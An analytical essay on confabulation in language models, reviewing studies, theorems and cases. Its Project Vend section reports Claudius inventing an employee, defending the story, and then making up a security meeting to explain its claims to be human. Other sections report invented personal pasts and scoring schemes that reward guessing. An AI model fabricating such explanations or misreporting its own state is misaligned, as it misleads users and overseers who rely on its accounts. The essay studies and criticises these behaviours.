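It also confessed to inventions it hadn't made 11 percent of the time, so more than one in five of its admissions was wrong. It's also easier to find fault with a finished answer than to know in advance that one is about to make something up. Even so, if a model can attach a mostly reliable warning to its answer, it is hard to argue that the unlabelled invention was the best it could do. OpenAI reports that when confessions fail, the model has usually misunderstood its instructions or missed its own mistake. Only the missed mistakes resemble the director's, and they were a small minority in these tests.

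A single instruction can sometimes suppress confabulation. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied conversations in which a user describes a personal experience and invites the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model made up a past on about 40 percent of turns, with details such as pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. An instruction not to claim a past cut the rate from 39 percent to 1 percent, while an unrelated rule did not have this effect. With a plain assistant prompt and no character to play, the model still invented a past on 22 percent of turns.

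A model has no childhood, so there is no information about one that could be unavailable to it in Bortolotti's sense. The invention might still benefit the user. Someone going through a breakup may feel less alone if the chatbot claims to have been through one, though perhaps only until she remembers that it can't have. Chen did not measure that kind of comfort. The study tested whether the inventions made users more dependent on the model, but 19 pairs of dialogues were too few to settle the question. The developer might also benefit if people return to a chatbot they feel close to. But a model can respond warmly to a user's breakup without claiming to have had one.

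A model can often look up facts about the world, whereas amnesic patients can rarely look up facts about their own past. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It could search the web but often quoted prices without doing any research. The follow-up report, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), describes telling newer models to check prices and delivery times with their research tools before replying. The models then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but these were also more realistic. Customers may have preferred the earlier answers until an order arrived late or the shop ran out of money.

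### The invented April Fool's joke

The best-known case of a model apparently talking itself out of trouble comes from the same shop. The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius. On 31 March 2025, it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, the company helping to run the experiment. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no such person, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to sign the contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address.

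The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never happened, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as a joke. It gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

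This looks very much like Henry's story about adopting his children. Claudius had made claims that contradicted its instructions, which described it as a digital agent, and the invented meeting reconciled the two. Such a story could also plausibly help, because a model continues the text in its context. A record full of claims to be human makes another such claim more likely, but once a note explains those claims as a prank, returning to the shopkeeper's role becomes the natural continuation.

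Anthropic found features that promote grammar and self-consistency in a related model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a trick prompt led the model to start giving instructions for a bomb, these features kept it going to the end of the sentence, although it had already detected that it should refuse. It then refused in the next sentence. This makes the story about Claudius more believable, but finishing a sentence is very different from recovering after a day of confusion.

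Claudius could also have recovered first, with the meeting as a by-product. Employees had just told it that it was a language model, which was consistent with its instructions. The shop's full history was also too long for the model to take in at once, so it may no longer have had access to some of the messages in which it claimed to be human. Chen's experiments with smaller models suggest that this could matter. When Chen deleted disruptive turns from a conversation, the model returned to its earlier stance towards the user, but when the turns stayed in, it hardly recovered. Anthropic says it is not clear why the episode happened or how Claudius recovered.

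One unrepeated episode can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could. Researchers could start many copies of the model from the record as it stood on the morning of 1 April. They could leave the invented meeting in some copies' notes, delete it from others, and in the rest replace it with a true note that Claudius is a language model and that its claims to be a person were mistakes. If the copies with the true note recovered as often as those with the invented meeting, then a coherent account would have helped the model recover whether or not it was true.

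Even if the invented meeting did end the episode, earlier inventions had caused it. Claudius made up Sarah, defended her when challenged, and then claimed to have attended a contract signing in person. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls this pattern "snowballing", where a model builds on a false premise to stay consistent with it. An assessment of whether confabulation helped should therefore include the day already lost to the earlier inventions.

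Any immediate benefit went to the task, since Claudius resumed work and customers could place orders again. Even that benefit was limited, because the shop's normal work included selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The story could have harmed Anthropic, the developer. Staff who believed that someone had tampered with Claudius as a joke would have expected the trouble to end with the day, and would have had less reason to look for a fault in the model.

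It is harder to argue that Claudius itself benefited in the way Bortolotti thinks people do. Nobody has established that a model has wellbeing or self-esteem to protect, although Anthropic describes Claudius as irked and then alarmed. A model does have stored text that affects its later behaviour, and a story can change that influence for better or worse.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) show how confabulation by a model can go wrong. They studied agents that write a diagnosis of each failure and read it before trying again. In 16 simulated household tasks where the agent kept repeating itself, none of its 121 diagnoses mentioned the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave. The false accounts were consistent and guided action, and the agent kept giving them even though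 it saw the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the diagnoses were doing harm by wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent then solved two of the 16 tasks in one attempt instead of seven or eight. It solved none of the other 14 within ten attempts, and the researchers conclude that those tasks were too hard for it. But their figures for the original runs, when the false diagnoses were in memory, are difficult to reconcile. They report that the agent solved ten of those 14 tasks in two to nine attempts, but also that it solved none of the 16 within ten. If the figures of two to nine are right, the agent may have done better with some memory, even a false one, than with none.

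The runs mostly used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model now. A later model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in every diagnosis but still solved only two of the tasks, so the confabulations were probably not the main obstacle. Giving GPT-3.5-turbo a list of the actions that had actually failed worked slightly better. It then mentioned the right object in 86 percent of its diagnoses and solved three tasks. A true record gave the agent something to act on too, and the agent didn't need a confabulation to keep trying, because the surrounding program started the next attempt regardless.

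### Who can correct a model

Claudius invented Sarah while talking to someone who knew who worked at Andon Labs. The staff also knew that a language model can't wear a blazer. Bortolotti's argument about correction works best in cases like these, where the listeners have the facts. Some errors come to light even without a knowledgeable listener. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, which somebody was bound to notice.

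Most people who ask a chatbot a factual question don't know the answer. Unlike the director's colleagues or Henry's family, they may have nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with unless they think to look it up elsewhere. The model's explanations of its own workings are even harder to check. A user can easily confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95, but not that Claude carried a 1. Anthropic says its researchers need a few hours to understand the circuits they find, even for prompts of only tens of words.

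A correction also has to work once someone offers it. When the Andon Labs employee said there was no Sarah, Claudius defended the story and added to it, much as HW did with the adoptions. A model can also accept a correction and then fail to stick to it. One employee asked Claudius why it offered a discount to Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

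## What a model gives up by never fabricating

Developers could stop a model from inventing birthdays and colleagues by making it answer "I don't know" to every question, but nobody would use it. The practical question is how much a model has to give up to fabricate less. Several groups of researchers have proved theorems about this. Each theorem applies only to a particular kind of model or way of scoring answers, and developers can often choose a model or scoring method that it doesn't cover, so the theorems don't support some writers' conclusion that models will always make things up.

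### Generating a statement and judging one

Kalai and colleagues begin with the task of judging whether a finished statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from E.

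Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid". Otherwise it counts as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- *err* is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a statement.
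- *err_iiv* is the share of test statements that the model misjudges ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?").
- *|V|* and *|E|* are the numbers of valid statements and errors.
- *δ* measures how far the model departs from the training text. It is the difference between how often the model generates a statement it would accept as valid and how often those same statements occur in the text.

The proof covers the two ways a model can misjudge a statement. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability must have gone to errors. This is because the accepted statements already have about the right total probability when δ is small, and the rejected valid statements can't hold much, since there are few of them and each gets at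 most 1/|E|.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model has to name one of 365 dates. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is one half. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

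The same inequality covers errors not caused by missing facts. Older language models predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence about a man, because both end in "out of". It will therefore get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Abstaining would have prevented the wrong counts, but the better model prevented them and still gave an answer.

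### Facts that appear once

A model can't work out a person's birthday by reasoning. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. Their example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. People write sentences like this all the time, so a model that predicts text well should give them some probability. This is useful in a phone keyboard, which can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the model writes such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false.

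Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model can be expected to fabricate. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday. About 20 percent of further statements from the same source would then concern birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the source will write about such birthdays just as often and have to guess the dates, so it should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

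Kalai and colleagues extend this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their bound subtracts correction terms from the 20 percent, which shrink as the training data grows. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the error rate is at least about 8 percent for a million training examples and 18 percent for 100 million. They also describe an algorithm with δ at zero whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen once, so the bound could not be much higher.

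This argument does not excuse invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear many times in a large body of text, since other papers cite them and authors list them on their web pages. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of such works, and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store them all. If the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation appeared repeatedly in the training text, the theorem does not explain why three chatbots got it wrong.

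### Why the bound does not apply to every assistant

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the inequality. For example, the training text may always state a certain person's birthday, while the model accepts only "I don't know", a statement it generates every time and the text never contains. Then δ equals 1, and the bound falls below zero.

The bound therefore applies to models that fit their training text closely. Base models fit it closely because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a base model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so successful training will already have corrected this. Post-training doesn't have to preserve this fit. In a multiple-choice test that both papers reproduce, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before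 reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that would never hallucinate. It would answer questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and say "I don't know" to anything else. Its range would be limited, but it would be more useful than a model that abstains every time.

A large δ is a kind of miscalibration, but it isn't necessarily a fault in an assistant. It only measures whether the model produces certain statements as often as the training text does. An assistant that abstains whenever it is unsure won't match those frequencies, because people who write about a birthday usually know the date. Its confidence can still match how often it is right, which is the kind of calibration that matters to a user. By abstaining, the assistant gives up some resemblance to its training text, which is useful in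 a phone keyboard but not in an answer about someone's birthday.

### Always valid, but never complete

A second group of theorems concerns how much a model can generate if it avoids invalid statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets up a game between an adversary and a generator. Both have the same list of "languages", each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each reveal, the generator must produce a new string from the language, and it gets no feedback on whether it has succeeded.

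Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can always reach a point after which everything it produces is valid. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identifying the language the adversary picked is impossible in general. The generator succeeds by restricting itself to a narrower set of outputs that are safe to produce.

A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers instead of strings. Suppose the list contains the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, the set of numbers from 0 up, the set from −1 up, the set from −2 up, and so on. The adversary has revealed 4, −2, 0, 7 and −5. Every set on the list that contains −5 also contains every number above it, so the generator can produce 8, 9, 10 and so on without ever making a mistake.

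But this generator never produces −6. If the adversary picked the set of all whole numbers, the generator misses infinitely many valid numbers, namely −6 and everything below it. If the adversary picked the set from −5 up, any number below −5 that the generator produced would be invalid. Waiting doesn't help, because if −6 turns up, the same doubt arises about −7, and if it doesn't, the adversary may just be holding it back.

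*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own algorithm runs into this problem. The algorithm keeps a chain of languages that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far down the chain. At first it generates too broadly, producing invalid strings. Its later output is valid but may come from a smaller and smaller part of the language.

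Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that a generator cannot achieve both validity and breadth on any list of languages where identifying the right one is impossible. A generator has breadth if it eventually becomes able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. Their proof covers every program that writes one token at a time, which includes today's language models. It also holds when the examples are random draws instead of an adversary's choices, and when the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, provided in the latter case that it eventually settles on a fixed range of output.

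A model that never fabricates does lose full breadth, but the loss is easy to exaggerate, because the model may still be able to say a good deal. Kalavasis and colleagues mention later work by Kleinberg and Wei, who designed an algorithm that eventually stops producing invalid strings and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. Breadth also isn't a measure of creativity, because it counts strings regardless of their worth, and assessing creativity takes experiments with real models.

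The generator in the game also sees no examples of mistakes, which developers routinely provide. If a teacher also labelled invalid numbers, the generator could start by assuming that every whole number was valid and narrow that assumption when it learned that −6 was not. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with such examples, validity and breadth are compatible for every countable list of languages. They take this as support for post-training with human feedback. However, the generator in the proof can see as many examples as it needs, whereas real feedback covers only a tiny share of the mistakes a model could make.

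The game also doesn't allow labelled guesses. A number is either in the language or not, and the generator can't mark −6 as a possible member. A chatbot can present an uncertain possibility as a guess instead of asserting it, so it can keep some of the breadth that a strictly valid generator loses. Theorists continue to make the game more realistic. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), for instance, limits the generator's memory.

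### An auction inside the model

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) looks for the trade-off at a later stage, when the parts of a trained model combine their information into one answer. In his example, a user asks how negotiations between two countries ended. The model has learned that they were discussing a trade agreement, but not what happened. It could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15 percent. It could answer that it has no information, which leaves what it learned unused, or that it is unsure about everything, which is untrue. Or it could answer that the countries were discussing a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome.

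That last answer seems to have everything one could want. Karpowicz objects that it may irritate a user who hoped for something more decisive. Perhaps it would, but a theorem about the inside of a model can't establish a claim about users.

The main theorem treats the model's parts, such as its attention heads (components that move information between words), as bidders in an auction. Each part holds some knowledge, reports it honestly or otherwise, and receives or makes a payment. Karpowicz asks for four properties:

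- *Truthfulness.* Honest reporting is each part's best move, whatever the others report.
- *Conservation.* The payments add up to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as a ban on creating knowledge from nothing.
- *Participation.* No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- *Optimality.* The answer is the best one that the reported knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no auction can have all four properties when the parts "contest" the relevant knowledge, which roughly means that they all hold the same relevant fact.

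A case with two parts, A and B, shows why. Both hold the same fact, and each can reveal or withhold it. An older theorem in economics shows that truthfulness and optimality determine the payments except for a side payment to each part, which can depend only on what the *other* part reports. Conservation requires the two side payments to add up to a certain credit, which in the simplest case is the number of different facts revealed. That number is 0 if both parts withhold the fact and 1 otherwise, because revealing it twice adds nothing.

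Write a₁ for A's side payment when B reveals the fact and a₀ for when B withholds it, and define b₁ and b₀ for B in the same way. The payments must then satisfy four equations:

a₁ + b₁ = 1, a₀ + b₁ = 1, a₁ + b₀ = 1, a₀ + b₀ = 0

Adding the first and last equations gives a total of 1 for all four payments. Adding the middle two gives 2 for the same payments, so no solution exists. If A and B held different facts, the credit would be 2 when both revealed them, so both totals would be 2 and the payments could balance.

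The algebra works, but it describes something very different from confabulation. The payments fail to balance when every part holds the same fact. When a model invents an obscure person's birthday, no part holds the date, so there is nothing about it to contest. The proof also doesn't test the link between payments that add up to zero and answers free of invention, which is Karpowicz's interpretation.

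Karpowicz acknowledges how much the result depends on its assumptions. The proof never uses the participation assumption. The payments can balance if honesty only has to be the best move on average, or if one part stays idle. The conflict also disappears if some available answer can express the whole relevant truth. An answer can still be true when the payments don't balance.

Two further theorems replace the payments with the penalties that developers use in training, which are larger when a forecast gave less probability to what happened. Suppose one part gives the actual next word a probability of 90 percent and another gives it 10 percent. Their penalties average 1.20, but the penalty for their averaged forecast of 50 percent is only 0.69. Karpowicz calls the difference a sign of excess confidence, which is an odd name here because the combined forecast is less confident than the first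 part's forecast.

The last version applies to transformers, the design behind most language models, where the gap never disappears. In Karpowicz's toy model, the most likely word after "The quick brown" is the right one, "fox", with a probability of 31.6 percent, yet the gap is 5.56. Counting two parts of the model as one changes the gap without changing any output. Karpowicz accepts that the gap therefore cannot show whether an answer is unsupported.

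A simpler result in the same paper is more helpful for deciding what to suppress. Drawing a conclusion from what one knows makes new content available, so a ban on all new content would also prevent useful reasoning. Karpowicz suggests instead checking whether an answer follows from an approved body of evidence.

A developer who enforced this check strictly would also lose correct answers that the model learned in training, and would still let some false ones through. If the approved documents describe Australia's population and largest cities but never mention its capital, a model that correctly answers "Canberra" from memory fails the check. A model could pass, however, when it claims that water boils at 100°C on the summit of Everest, if an approved document wrongly says that water boils at that temperature at every altitude.

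Checking for falsehood directly is harder. According to Karpowicz's summary of *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), an automatic detector cannot reliably learn to spot hallucinations from correct examples alone, but it can once experts supply labelled errors. The same solution works for the number game.

### Paying for wrong answers

Developers can still train an assistant to abstain when it is unsure, despite these theorems, but the usual tests discourage this because they reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still lead graders to rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up details.

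Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help much while all the prominent benchmarks reward guessing.

They propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

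p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule is the same as ordinary grading.

Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that every question should state the confidence threshold for answering. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies between users, so developers are unlikely to agree on one hidden threshold. If each question states its threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

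### A thousand questions

The price of abstaining depends on how a model's confidence is distributed. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and its confidence is accurate, so that it gets 80 percent of the answers right when it is 80 percent confident. If it answered everything, the results might look like this:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
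| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 60% | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 685 | 315 |

At each threshold, the model answers only the questions where its confidence is higher than t:

| Threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1,000 | 685 | 315 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 0.5 | 750 | 630 | 120 | 55 | 195 |
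| t = 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 305 | 295 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 avoids 195 errors and loses 55 correct answers, or about three and a half errors avoided for each correct answer lost. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids only 100 more errors and loses another 250 correct answers. At 0.9, the model declines many questions that it would usually get right.

Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much errors harm the user. If an error harms her as much as a correct answer helps her, the model is worth 510 points to her at t = 0.5 (630 − 120), 370 if it always guesses, and 360 at t = 0.9. If an error harms her nine times as much as a correct answer helps, perhaps because she is checking drug doses, the model is worth 200 points at t = 0.9, but −450 at t = 0.5 and −2,150 if it always guesses.

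These figures assume that the model's confidence is accurate. If it were right on only 85 percent of the 400 questions where it is 95 percent confident, then at t = 0.9 it would get 340 right and 60 wrong, for a score of −200, and would do better to abstain on everything. How well a strict threshold prevents errors therefore depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. But better knowledge reduces errors without this trade-off. If the model could look up the answers to the 100 questions on which it is 10 percent confident and become 95 percent confident, it would answer more questions correctly at every threshold.

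The 55 correct answers at t = 0.5 are lost only if the model withholds its guesses. If it instead answered each of those 250 questions with a guess labelled as unreliable, the user would receive 55 right answers and 195 wrong ones, and could check the ones that mattered to her. The proposed scoring rule has no category for labelled guesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out hedging, clarifying questions and differences in how serious an error is. A grader would have to count labelled guesses as ordinary answers and deduct points for the 195 wrong ones, or count them as "I don't know" and give no credit for the 55 right ones.

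## Studies in which invented content proved useful

Researchers have to use invented text in a task to find out whether it improves the result, because a theorem about error rates can't show this. Several groups have tried this with dialogues, archives, search engines, molecules and mathematics. The value of their results depends largely on who knew the content was invented and what checks would have caught it if it was wrong.

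### Do inventions read more like stories?

Sui and colleagues' definition of confabulation includes a narrative impulse. To measure it, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories, and used its estimated probability that a text is a story as the text's "narrativity" score. Given a story and a non-story, classifiers of this kind ranked the story higher 81 to 85 percent of the time.

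They scored the replies in three collections of dialogues, each of which labels replies as truthful or "hallucinated". The means were as follows:

| Dataset | Who wrote the invented replies | Invented | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on instruction | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| BEGIN | People and early language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |

The invented replies are more story-like on average each time, but the first two datasets are weak evidence about models that fill gaps. People wrote FaithDial's replies while answering questions for an earlier project, and crowd workers labelled them afterwards. The truthful group also includes replies labelled "generic" and "uncooperative", which are unlikely to read like stories. Sui and colleagues also compared the invented replies with versions that annotators had edited to be faithful to a source, and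 the originals were again more story-like. That comparison avoids the problem with generic replies, but annotators who rewrite a chatty reply to match a source will presumably cut the anecdotes, whether or not they are true.

In HaluEval, ChatGPT was instructed to invent content. *Critical Confabulation*, the 2025 sequel by Sui, Duede, Long and So, reprints the instruction, which told ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator" and write something plausible but factually incorrect. The replies are therefore closer to fiction on request than to confabulation. The difference in narrativity is also tiny. The medians are 0.669 and 0.664, and the 75th percentile is higher for the truthful replies than for the invented ones.

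The remaining dataset, BEGIN, has about 2,400 replies, some written by people and some by GPT-2 and two other old systems. Sui and colleagues pool the human and model replies, so it isn't clear how large the gap is for the models alone.

They also fitted a regression that uses a reply's narrativity to predict whether it is labeled "hallucinated". Raising the narrativity from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the predicted chance of that label from about 66 to 69 percent. With 43,842 replies, even a relationship this weak is statistically significant.

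Narrativity is linked even more weakly to coherence. Sui and colleagues measured coherence with another classifier, trained to spot dialogues that researchers had deliberately scrambled. More story-like texts scored higher, but the pseudo R² was 0.004, so narrativity explains almost none of the variation. In the fitted model, coherence rises only from about 0.61 for a text with no narrativity to 0.69 for a pure story. The gap of 0.1 in narrativity between FaithDial's invented and truthful replies would so correspond to a difference in coherence of less than 0.01. Neither regression directly compares the coherence of invented and truthful replies, although their argument depends on that comparison.

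Even a strong correlation would not show whether story-like inventions are valuable. Sui and colleagues cite research in which stories helped patients make sense of an illness and persuaded people better than arguments did, particularly about health. But those patients were describing things that had happened to them. If a chatbot invents a side effect, describing it persuasively makes matters worse. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say narrativity causes coherence, and that only experiments with people could show whether users benefit.

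### Gaps in the archive

The archive proposal in *Critical Confabulation* builds on the work of literary scholar Saidiya Hartman, who uses what she calls "critical fabulation" to tell stories of what might have happened to people who barely appear in the archives of slavery. Sui, Duede, Long and So wanted to know whether language models could help scholars do this on a larger scale.

The researchers used a collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought, some never widely distributed. To make sure models were not just remembering the answers, they searched the whole public training set of OLMo-2, an open model, and removed every document with at least 100 sentence matches, about a fifth of the total. From the rest, they selected 156 people whose names hardly appear in the training data. OpenAI's o3 model then condensed the documents about each person into a timeline, typically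 of six one-sentence events. Experts in African American studies checked 30 timelines and judged 98.3 percent of the events correct, though a third of the timelines lacked some of the person's most significant events.

In the test, a model sees a timeline with one event hidden and has to write the missing sentence. For example, if the documents show a woman teaching at a school in 1891 and addressing a church convention in 1896, the model might have to supply an event for 1893. The prompt always gives the date range, and in half the conditions it also gives the type of event, such as a job or a relationship.

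The best score was 59.7 percent, by GPT-5-chat. A program converted the model's sentence and the hidden one into lists of numbers, and the answer counted as correct if the lists were similar enough. To set the threshold, one history undergraduate labelled generated events from 30 timelines as similar or different to the originals, under instructions to judge the narrative and "not their real-world historical accuracy". A generated event could therefore pass with a minor detail wrong, or fail despite fitting the evidence because the documents recorded something else. The student reported that the model did better on broad statements about a person than on fine-grained facts, and that it often misdated or repeated events.

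The score is hard to apply to a real gap, where there is no hidden sentence to compare the filler with. Even if about six in ten fillers resemble what happened, the historian can't tell which ones do. The test also hides events that somebody wrote down, and the events missing from archives may be different in kind. Models did best on jobs and appointments, at 44.8 percent on average, and worst on a person's beliefs and changes of mind, at 24.9 percent.

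*Critical Confabulation* also tested whether models do better when the prompt invites invention. The results were mixed, although the paper concludes that such prompts reliably help. With the type of event given, GPT-5-chat scored 55.5 percent with the plain instruction and 59.7 percent with a prompt that cast it as a storytelling historian and asked for "bold, creative inference". A similar prompt raised OLMo-2-7B from 38.5 to 58.8 percent but lowered the larger OLMo-2-32B from 48.4 to 34.3 percent. A prompt based on Sui and colleagues' own definition of confabulation helped nine of the 18 models in the main table and hurt the other nine.

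The most dependable prompt raised the scores of 14 of the 18 models, and the average gain across all 18 was less than one point. It told the model to consult a document it couldn't see, but it also gave the document's real title, collection and year of publication, so the improvement may have come from this extra evidence. Asking outright for a false answer made nearly every model do worse, and more randomness in the choice of words lowered scores slightly.

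Such a tool labels its filler as a guess, and a historian can check it against the surrounding documents. The guess may well be useful for suggesting where to look next.

### Documents that exist only to be searched with

Search engines provide a cleaner test because they can use an invented text and then discard it. Many compare texts by meaning, using an encoder that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. A short question often doesn't look much like the document that answers it, so an encoder needs many examples of matching questions and documents to learn the connection.

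Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, found a way around this called HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings). A language model first writes a passage that answers the question but need not be accurate. The encoder turns this passage into a vector, and the engine returns the real documents whose vectors are closest. Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened. The model may give the wrong year and make up an engineer, but its passage will still resemble an encyclopaedia entry about a bridge, and so will the document the user needs. Gao and colleagues expected most of the false details to be lost when the encoder compressed the passage into a vector.

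On a standard set of web searches from 2019, HyDE raised the score for ranking relevant documents in the top ten from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100. A keyword search engine scored 50.6. The system's designer knows that the passage is invented, and users see only real documents. A badly wrong passage could still lead the engine to irrelevant ones.

It is less clear that the invented parts of the passage improve retrieval. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspected that the language models had already learned the answers. They tested HyDE and a similar method on three collections of claims to fact-check, and split the claims by whether the generated passage contained a sentence that followed from the true evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, the passage contained such a sentence for 83.5 percent of the claims in FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia. For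 these claims, HyDE retrieved 40 percent of the evidence in its top five results, compared with 23.4 percent for the rest. Searching with the bare claim retrieved 26.8 percent. Results were similar for other models and collections.

So HyDE seems to work mainly when the model knows something relevant. The comparison doesn't quite show that passages without the evidence made the search worse, because the 26.8 percent covers all the claims, and claims that a model knows nothing about may be harder for any search engine. But *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) also found that the benefit shrinks when the model doesn't know the subject and may add entities that don't exist. Gao and colleagues' results fit this too, since larger models generally know more. In the same web searches, HyDE scored 48.9 with a model of 11 billion parameters, 53.8 with 52 billion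 and 61.3 with 175 billion.

A more direct test is to remove the unsupported words and see whether the search gets worse. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) had a model propose extra search terms, then kept only those that it produced consistently and that appeared in documents from a first search. HyDE added 57.5 terms per query that no relevant document supported, while the filtered method added 4.3. Across four collections together, the filtered method scored 0.403 and HyDE 0.399, a difference well within chance, so the search worked about as well without the 53 extra unsupported terms.

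Query2doc, another method that adds a generated passage, scored 0.411, a small but statistically significant improvement over the filter. Jaiswal and colleagues say that faithfulness does not measurably worsen results, which is true in comparison with HyDE but not quite true in comparison with Query2doc. Searching with no added text scored 0.410, so adding it made almost no difference on these four collections when results are averaged over old and new search engines. With SPLADE, a strong engine that has learned which words matter, generated text usually made results worse. HyDE was most useful in 2022, as a way to improve a weak search engine.

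### False descriptions of molecules

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Can Hallucinations Help?* that invented content can help even when nothing filters it out. They had a language model describe molecules in English, usually with mistakes, from strings of characters that encode atoms and bonds. They then gave a model each string and its description and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the molecule can inhibit HIV. They tested seven models on five datasets and measured ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a molecule with the property above one without it, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

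The main example is Falcon3-Mamba-7B, which averaged 45.5 with accurate text from PubChem, a chemical database, and 53.7 with descriptions by GPT-4o. The gain of 8.2 points took the model from below chance, which is 50, to slightly above it. Most of the gain came from ClinTox, a dataset about drugs that failed clinical trials because they were toxic, where the score rose from 24.6 to 53.6. The ClinTox test set has only 148 molecules, of which 11 failed. With so few, a model answering at random would score nine or more points away from 50 about a third of the time. A score of 24.6 is also more informative than 53.6, because reversing the model's ratings would give 75.4. The invented descriptions seem to have removed a consistent error without adding much knowledge.

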